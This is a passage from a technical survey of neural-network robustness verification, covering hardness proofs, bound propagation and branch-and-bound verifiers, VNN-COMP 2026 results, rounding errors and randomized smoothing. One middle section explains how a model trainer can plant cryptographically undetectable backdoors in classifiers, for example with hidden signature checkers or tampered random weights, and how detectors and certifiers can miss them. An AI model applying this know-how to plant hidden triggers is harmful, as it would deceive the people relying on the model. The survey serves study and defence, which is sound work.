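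Soltanalian proved that such noise does not make verification easy in general. Each starting weight lies between −1 and 1 and receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) before rounding. If a sound and complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every starting network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists think NP is not contained in BPP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose hidden units read at most three inputs each.

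The proof uses the clause network from the 3-SAT section. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses an assignment can leave false. When u = 1, the formula is unsatisfiable, but its maximum is only 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula with m clauses, however large m is. The network has up to 14m + 4 weights and constants, so for large m, small changes to all of them can easily shift the output by more than 1/3.

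Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold of 19m/60, halfway between these values, leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

The effect of the noise also grows with m, so the constants matter. Changing a hidden unit's weight by δ moves the output by at most 2δ anywhere in the cube, because no input exceeds 1 and the model clips every output weight to between −2 and 2. Similar factors apply to the other weights and constants, and all the factors together add up to at most 23m. The average size of a Gaussian change is about 0.8 standard deviations, so on average the noise moves the output by at most

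23m × 0.8 × 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.009m,

while the margin is about 0.017m. A sum of many independent changes rarely ends up far above its average. The noise therefore changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is about 1 in 3,000 for m = 64, the smallest case in the proof. A fast verifier for noisy networks would give a fast randomized algorithm for Håstad's problem: build the network, add the noise and run the verifier with a time limit.

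Soltanalian also measured how much noise this kind of bound tolerates, using up to 128 copies of a network for eight clauses. The tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 for any number of copies when all of them encoded an unsatisfiable formula, but when only one did, it fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as copies were added.

The noisy network still encodes the formula, so it is no more like a trained network than the original was. The theorem shows that verification can be hard even when the weights have no exact coincidences. Trained networks might still be easy to verify for other reasons, such as having large margins or few hidden units that switch on or off within the ball. Much larger noise might also make verification easier, since enough of it would erase the formula.

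### Backdoors that look like honest training

Cryptography provides evidence about trained networks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on almost any application by altering the application slightly, so it can produce adversarial examples on demand. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

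They give three constructions, which differ in what the bank can inspect and in what must be computationally hard:

| Classifier | What the bank can inspect | Assumption | What the key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | Choose the label |
| One hidden layer of cosine units, random hidden weights | All weights and training data | Standard lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Flip the label |
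| One hidden layer of ReLU units, random hidden weights | All weights and training data | Planted cliques are hard to detect | Turn a negative label positive |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Any such function can be used to build a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the label specified in the message. Otherwise, it behaves as before.

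Even someone who reads the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the old and new classifiers differ. So if the original classifier was robust, the new one has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient attack can find any. The 3-SAT reduction shows only that hard cases exist, but with this construction anyone can generate one by drawing a new key. However, the signature checker may be visible in the weights, so a verifier could refuse to certify any network that contains one.

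The cosine construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the whole network. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g and b are random, and training sets only the output weights. The company chooses a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if g·x + b = 0.1 and g·k = 3.5, the unit's output changes from 0.81 to −0.81. The theorem assumes that the score isn't extremely close to zero, so reversing every hidden output also reverses the score's sign.

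If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the vectors g from ordinary Gaussian draws without k. The company can run the prescribed training procedure on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random numbers.

In the ReLU construction, the hidden weights vary slightly more in one secret direction than in the others. Moving an input in that direction raises the average output of the hidden units above the decision threshold. The construction relies on the assumption that a random version of the mutual-friends problem is hard: no efficient algorithm can tell a random friendship network of n people from one with a hidden group of mutual friends much smaller than √n. The paper only sketches the proof for this construction.

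### What undetectable backdoors mean for certification

If a backdoor is undetectable, every efficient, sound verifier must fail to certify almost all honestly trained networks at the radius the backdoor uses, even if those networks are perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored networks at that radius, because their inputs have adversarial examples. If it could certify more than a tiny fraction of the honest networks, running it would distinguish the two kinds of network, and the backdoor would be detectable.

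Unlike the 3-SAT results, this argument applies to nearly every network that a particular procedure produces. It relies on cryptographic assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, and it matters only if the honestly trained networks are robust at the backdoor's radius. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an idealized training algorithm that produces such robust networks.

For the cosine networks, this supposition looks doubtful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that an efficient adversary without the key can outperform the key holder. This is probably because the key is longer than necessary. It has length at least 2, but even a random shift of length 1 typically changes the angle in each cosine by about a full turn, which tends to scramble the score. An attack that works without the key must succeed about as often on honest networks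 as on backdoored ones, or it could be used to distinguish them. Honest networks would then also have adversarial examples at that radius, and a verifier would be right not to certify them. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives little evidence that efficient verifiers fail to certify robust networks.

The proofs also don't cover ordinary deep networks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box framework applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, but their undetectability is only a conjecture. Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability for a class of deep networks, even against detectors with unlimited computing time, up to a small statistical error. However, the networks' first layer is random and frozen,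 and the backdoor produces the opposite fault, in which very different inputs receive nearly the same output. This fault has no direct bearing on whether a label stays constant in a ball.

The bank can also supply the random numbers for training and ask the company to prove that it used them. Such a proof would rule out backdoors planted by tampering with the randomness, but it currently takes far more computation than the training itself.

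### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Its introductory example is a program that should add numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always correct.

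The paper applies the same idea to classifiers and other predictors. It replaces a query at the input of interest with queries at random points that look like ordinary data, where an accurate model is usually right. This requires the true labels to be close to a function with suitable structure, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have such structure.

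Averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of the input needs less structure. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralizes any backdoor whose perturbations are small compared with the noise, but a company that knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with larger perturbations. The 2024 paper adds that a company targeting one input can corrupt the whole neighbourhood around it. The averaged label there is then wrong but constant, and a robustness certificate would still be valid because it guarantees only that the label is constant.

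Backdoors planted by altering training labels are less secure. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that teaches a network a trigger rule from labelled examples is an algorithm for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. This doesn't contradict the 2022 results, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers. The argument also applies to reconstructing a trigger rule once examples are available, not to detecting a backdoor.

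### Some weights, every input

Certifying a network means deciding whether every input in a ball keeps its label. Robust training involves deciding whether any choice of weights achieves this. That seems harder, because a proposed set of weights is no longer a short proof: checking it means certifying the network, which is already coNP-complete.

The order of "there is a u" and "for every v" matters. Let u and v each be 0 or 1. For every v there is a u equal to it, but no single u equals every v. A single u can satisfy other conditions for every v. For example, u = 1 guarantees that at least one of u and v is 1.

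Questions of the form "there is ... such that for every ..." belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP make up the first level, and each further level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every". Complexity theorists generally believe all the levels are different, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. If they are right, the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ would stay intractable even with a machine that answered every NP question instantly.

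Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, even when the network has to be robust at only one input. They start from a logical formula with two groups of variables and build a network that computes it, where the adjustable weights represent one group and the inputs represent the other. The problem restricts which weights are allowed, since otherwise setting all the weights of an ordinary network to zero would make its output constant and therefore robust.

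Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. That is plausible, but the theorem is weak evidence for it. Attacking a network is itself NP-complete, yet attacks on trained networks usually succeed, so worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how hard these problems are in practice. Many of the broken defences had been evaluated with faulty attacks, which is a simpler explanation.

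Marro and Lombardi describe a defence called Counter-Attack that can reverse the asymmetry. It runs an exact attack of radius ε on every input it receives and flags the input if the attack succeeds. If an attacker flips an input's label by changing the input by at most ε, the original is within ε of the new input and has a different label, so the defence flags the new one. To get past the defence with a larger change, the attacker must find a mislabelled input such that every input within ε of it has the same label. This is a "there is ... for every ..." problem, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

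### One trigger for every image

A common kind of backdoor uses a trigger, such as a small sticker that makes a classifier label any photograph "dog". Finding such a backdoor means deciding whether some sticker makes the classifier label every photograph carrying it "dog". Wurm proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks when the sticker's position is fixed and its pixels take values from a finite list.

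Testing one sticker is an ordinary verification query in which all the other pixels may vary. A three-by-three-pixel patch with 256 grey levels allows 256⁹ stickers, or about 5 × 10²¹. Wurm's theorem implies that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can always replace this search with polynomially many verification queries. Practical scanners search heuristically, so they may miss a trigger.

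The proof fails if pixels can take any real value. The sticker sets some of a formula's variables, the rest of the image sets the others, and the network counts how many clauses are true. The trigger works if no image can make every clause true. In Wurm's network, setting X to 1/2 makes both X and ¬X count as false, so the clause (X ∨ ¬X ∨ X) counts as false even though it is true for both X = 0 and X = 1. A sticker with fractional values can therefore make the trigger work when no sticker with 0/1 values would. The reduction for adversarial examples avoids this problem because the attacker there wants a high count.

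It is still unknown whether the real-valued problem is equally hard. Wurm suggests that such impossible in-between values might explain why gradient-based scanners sometimes report triggers that nobody planted, but this hasn't been tested.

### When the weights are uncertain

Memory faults and imprecise analog hardware can change a network's weights after training. A verifier then has to account for every combination of weights within the stated tolerances as well as every input. In Soltanalian's setting, by contrast, the verifier is given the noisy weights before it starts.

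Wurm shows that deciding whether some permitted weights and some input lead to a forbidden output is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of polynomial-equation problems from the previous section, even for networks whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. Verifying such a network is a single linear program when the weights are fixed, but uncertain weights introduce products of unknowns. For example, if an input of 1 passes through two connections with weights p and q, the output is pq, and the condition pq = 1 describes a curve that linear constraints can't express.

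The problem stays hard even if manufacturing tolerances shrink like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. But the proof needs some weights to be used on two connections, as in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight is used on only one connection and the case where only one weight is uncertain.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

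No known theorem establishes whether exact verification is hard or easy for typical networks trained by gradient descent on real data. Proving either would require specifying the data and the training procedure, and Marro and Lombardi point out that such average-case proofs are very difficult except in special cases.

There is some direct evidence that ordinary heuristic attacks come close to finding the nearest adversarial example on small networks. Marro and Lombardi computed the exact distance to that example for small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They then ran seven standard attacks and kept the shortest distance found for each image. On average, this distance was 2.04% to 4.65% longer than the exact one.

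This comparison is possible only where an exact solver can finish, so it can't show what happens on large networks. It also provides little evidence about how hard certification is. The attacks' errors were regular enough that one could predict the exact distance quite accurately from their results, but certification requires a proof.

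## How exact verifiers search, and what faster bounds give up

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks usually start by computing a quick bound on the network's output over the whole perturbation ball, rather than checking activation patterns one by one. If the bound is too loose to decide the query, they split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. The problem is still intractable in the worst case, but on a given network the number of cases depends largely on how loose the bounds are.

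### One function, three bounds

A function that is always zero is enough to show where the looseness comes from. Let

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose that a network computes the two terms with separate hidden units, a and b. The true maximum of f is 0.

Interval bounds give each unit a range of possible values and ignore any connection between units. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a − b is at most 1. This bound allows a = 1 and b = 0, which no single x can produce.

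The triangle relaxation also uses each unit's input. Suppose a unit computes h = max(0, z), and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The relaxation replaces this equation with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true values of h lie along its two lower sides, and no smaller convex region contains them all. In the example, the third inequality becomes a ≤ (x + 1)/2, while b is at least max(0, x). So a − b is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at x = 0. The relaxation allows a = 1/2 and b = 0 there, although both units have the same input.

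Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x ≤ 0, both units output 0, and if x ≥ 0, both output x. The maximum is 0 in each case.

A verifier that must show f never exceeds 0.6 can therefore stop after the triangle relaxation. If the threshold is 0.4, it has to split.

### Bounds by substitution

The triangle needs values of l and u for every unit, and these depend on the earlier layers. Finding the best values takes two linear programs per unit, and a large network can have millions of units. Bound propagation is faster because it keeps only one line above each unit's output and one below it. CROWN starts at the network's output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the original input, which is easy to maximize over an l∞ ball.

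In the example, the line above a is (x + 1)/2, and the line below b can be λx for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Substitution gives

f(x) ≤ 1/2 + (1/2 − λ)x,

whose maximum over the interval is 1/2 + |1/2 − λ|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1, no better than intervals, while a slope of 1/2 gives 1/2, as good as the full triangle. A version called α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so stopping the tuning early can make the bound looser but never unsound.

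Interval bounds take even less computation, but their errors compound with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed CROWN bounds for networks with 256 units per layer, then replaced those in some intermediate layers with interval bounds. The final bounds changed by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

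### Splitting until the answer is exact

A unit needs a relaxation only if its input can be positive at some points in the ball and negative at others. Otherwise the unit is always active or always zero, so its output is linear in its input. If the signs of k units' inputs remain undecided, a complete verifier may have to consider up to 2ᵏ cases.

Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided unit a switch s, equal to 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, with the constraints

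h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The constraints force h = z when the switch s is 1 and h = 0 when it is 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the switch settings. If the solver lets s take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation again, so the solver can start from that relaxation and make it exact by fixing one switch at a time.

Reluplex, the early verifier by Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting. It extends the simplex method for linear programs and temporarily lets a unit's output differ from the value its input implies. For example, take a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and look for an x between 0 and 1 whose output is at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex repairs the unit by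 raising its input to 0.5. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second unit's input −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, as it should be for a negative input, so every constraint holds and the search ends without a split. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They keep a list of open cases and compute a bound for each. If the bound settles a case, they drop it. Otherwise they pick an undecided unit and split the case into two, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

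The bounds have to take these choices into account, and a method called β-CROWN does this by adding a multiple of the new condition to the bound. Suppose unit b is active, so x ≥ 0. Then f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x = 1/2 − x/2, whose maximum over the original interval is still 1. Since x ≥ 0, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid. Choosing β = 1/2 cancels the x term and lowers the bound to 1/2. Updating the range of a's input to [0, 1] then shows that a is active too, so f is 0.

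According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this approach avoids solving a linear program for each case and lets a graphics processor bound thousands of cases at once. They found that memory then becomes the limit, mainly because of the tuned slopes rather than the network's weights.

Loose bounds can make the search exponential even when the answer is obvious. For example, the sum of k copies of f, each with its own separate input, is always zero, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of k/2. Splitting on one copy lowers that bound by only 1/2 in each of the two cases. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1/4, a verifier that uses only unit splits and triangle relaxations has to split on every copy, which produces 2ᵏ cases, or more than 10¹⁵ for k = 50.

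Adding the inequality a ≤ b for each copy would settle the question immediately. Cutting-plane methods look for extra inequalities like this. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a different technique, borrowed from logic solvers. It records combinations of unit states that led to a contradiction so that it can skip them later.

### From hours to seconds on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft, and has 300 ReLU units, so it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

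One property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a certain threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (the lowest score marks the best action). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits in total, an average of about 37,000 splits per network. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to decide the rest.

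Reluplex did much better than existing solvers. On eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit, it finished them all, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi finished three and timed out whenever it had to split into cases.

By 2026, three verifiers could each settle all 186 queries in the standard ACAS Xu benchmark within 116 seconds per query, according to Ladner and colleagues' report on that year's VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. One of them, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many queries. Faster hardware explains some of this improvement. The networks also have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting on hidden units. This doesn't work for an image with thousands of pixels, because there would be far too many boxes.

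### The limit of relaxing units separately

Without splitting, better relaxations can tighten the bounds only up to a limit if they treat each unit separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a large family of methods can never beat the tightest relaxation of this type. For ReLU networks, that is the triangle relaxation with every linear program solved exactly. The paper also computes this limit on real networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

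The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Robust error, measured here for l∞ balls, is 100% minus robust accuracy, so PGD gives a lower bound on it and relaxations give upper bounds.

| Training | Radius | Ordinary error | PGD | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangle bound | Faster bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
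| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound on robust error is about 10 percentage points lower than the faster bound. But the mixed-integer solver, which had up to an hour per image, showed that the true robust error is at most 34.37%, so the best triangle bound overestimates it by at least 27 points.

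In the zero function, the reason is that separate triangles for a and b still allow a = 1/2 and b = 0, even though the triangle is the best convex region for a single unit. A relaxation that treated the two units together could include the constraint a = b. Salman and colleagues therefore exclude joint relaxations from their result, which also doesn't apply to methods that split.

The looseness also depends on how a network computes its function. A network with no hidden units that always outputs 0 also computes f, and all of these bounds are exact for it. The usual network for the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 computes x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the triangle relaxation gives it a loose maximum of 1.5 instead of 1. This raises the question of which functions have a network that a given relaxation can bound exactly. Froese and colleagues cite Baader and colleagues (2024) and Mao and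 colleagues (2026) for work on what the common convex relaxations can express.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition exploits this dependence by replacing networks with equivalent ones that have more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Training networks to be easier to certify

The network in the last row of the table above comes from certified training, which uses the verifier to compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball and trains the network to minimise that bound. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at the points an attack finds. Certified training makes the network more robust and the verifier's bound tighter. For this network, the mixed-integer solver finished every image within the time limit, and the best triangle bound was within three percentage points of the true robust error.

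Loose bounds can work well in training because the network adapts to them. Salman and colleagues cite a method based on interval bounds that achieved the best certified accuracy of its time.

Training on relaxed bounds lowers ordinary accuracy. At radius 0.1, it gave an ordinary error of 4.09%, compared with 2.05% for normal training. The error rose to 39.22% at radius 0.3 and 67.97% at 0.4. These networks are small and the radii are large, but the trade-off also appears in newer work.

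Certified training does not always make exact verification easy, either. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with the CNN-7 architecture using MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

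| Images and l∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

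Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each. Together they used about 35 days of computing time and gave no answer.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At radius 2/255, the narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network could be more robust, because some of the images that timed out may be robust. The narrower network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

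### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Another approach avoids the search by bounding how fast the scores can change. Weng and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds usually gives a radius close to zero in deep networks. If each of 32 layers can double distances, for instance, the product is about four billion.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build a network entirely from steps that can't increase the l2 distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 1. These steps include orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths as rotations do, shifts of features between neighbouring image positions, and absolute values of some coordinates. With two classes and a score of 0.3, the network's label can't change within an l2 radius of 0.3. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, but the true radius may be larger.

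The main obstacle had been keeping the matrices orthogonal during training, which earlier methods did at great computational expense. LipNeXt uses cheap updates that keep them nearly orthogonal and corrects the remaining error once per pass through the training data. This allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion parameters:

| Images | Parameters | l2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
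|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows are separate networks trained for different radii. Training for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 percentage points. The same trade-off appears between methods. AOL, an older network, reaches 49.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, higher than LipNeXt trained without synthetic images, but it labels only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

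These figures aren't comparable with Kaulen's because the norms differ. An l2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, lets each value change by about 0.65 of a brightness level, while an l∞ radius of 2/255 lets each change by two levels.

### The 2026 verification competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, on cloud machines of equal cost. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Speed doesn't matter within the time limit. The organizers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points.

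α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 queries. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,813.6 and 1,725.5 points.

The organizers also included a deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then α-CROWN but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and gave answers on fewer benchmarks, so the lack of splitting isn't the only reason it found fewer.

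For most queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organizers count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem by turning random logical formulas into networks, much as the 3-SAT reduction does. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable, so their networks have a counterexample. The other fifty are unsatisfiable, so their networks have none. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

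| Tool | Proofs (of 50) | Counterexamples (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

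Penalties include counterexamples that failed the organizers' check. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

Four perfect scores are consistent with NP-completeness, since modern logic solvers can easily solve random formulas of this size. Even SobolBox, which only samples inputs and improves the best ones, found 49 of the 50 counterexamples. The proofs were harder. NNV and n2v found every counterexample but proved nothing, and ACT produced one proof.

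### Transformers and VGG-16

Known answers are especially useful when a tool does surprisingly well. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark has 200 queries about CIFAR-10 images at an l∞ radius of 1/255, on two small networks of about 70,000 parameters each. The benchmark excludes every image for which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, and every image that a basic bound could certify.

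ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111, and no tool found a counterexample. A program that always answered "robust" would have matched ACT's score. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because it excludes most of the images with adversarial examples. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its result here needs independent confirmation because the tool proved far fewer CIFAR-100 queries than α,β-CROWN did, 35 against 127, and received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

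VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is at the other extreme of size. The competition has 18 queries about it, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. If only one pixel can vary, the inputs to most hidden units change little, so those units stay active or stay at zero throughout the ball. Even when every pixel can vary, a small enough radius leaves few units undecided. These proofs don't mean that verifiers routinely certify such networks against perturbations of every pixel. The difficulty depends on the number of undecided units and the looseness of the bounds, and a network's total size predicts neither well.

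We also can't tell from eighteen selected queries what share of ordinary photographs a verifier could certify at a useful radius. Much smaller networks are sometimes harder to verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes the easiest queries. Its networks have at most 3.8 million parameters and were trained with CROWN bounds, but α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 40 of the 200 queries within 100 seconds each.

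### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

Rounding can undermine a verifier's proof in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations may lead it to accept a false bound. A property proved for the ideal network may also fail for the program people actually run, as with the networks that Szász and colleagues built.

Rounding errors can make Reluplex's results unsound. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Their program measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations from the original ones if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. A verifier can guard against these errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on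 an ordinary processor.

Careful rounding in the verifier doesn't solve the second problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

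This is enough to make a correct robustness proof fail for the program that actually runs. Suppose a classifier returns A when SoftSign(x) is at least 0.9375 and B otherwise, and consider the ball of inputs from 15 to 15.0000038. Over the real numbers, every input in the ball has label A, so a proof of robustness would be correct. The 32-bit program also returns A at the centre, 15.0000019, but it returns B at 15.00000286, which is therefore an adversarial example.

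LipNeXt's certificates have a similar weakness. A computer can store orthogonal matrices only approximately, so the network's true Lipschitz constant may be slightly above 1.

A robustness proof still holds after rounding if the margin it proves is larger than the most that rounding can reduce it. Suppose the proof shows that the correct class always leads by at least 0.01, and rounding changes each score by at most 0.001. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.002, so it stays positive. The limit on rounding error has to hold for every input in the ball and for the order of operations on the machine in use. A verifier that stops as soon as its bound is positive may prove a margin too small to cover the rounding error.

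The competition's organizers award full points for a borderline counterexample if the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, even when the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. They check every counterexample with one fixed version of one program, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample may still depend on how the network runs.

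The most direct approach is to verify the code that implements the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11%, incorrect answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time.

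## How randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier

Exact verifiers and relaxations both analyze the values a network's hidden units can take inside a perturbation ball. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying the smoothed classifier, g, instead of the base classifier, f. To certify g at an input x, a program only has to run f on noisy copies of x and count the labels. It doesn't need to analyze f's weights, so f can have any architecture or size.

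Moving x slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. If f labels nearly all the noisy copies of x "cat", it must therefore also label most of the noisy copies of a nearby input "cat". The certificate is a radius around x within which this argument guarantees that "cat" remains the majority label.

### The worst classifier consistent with p

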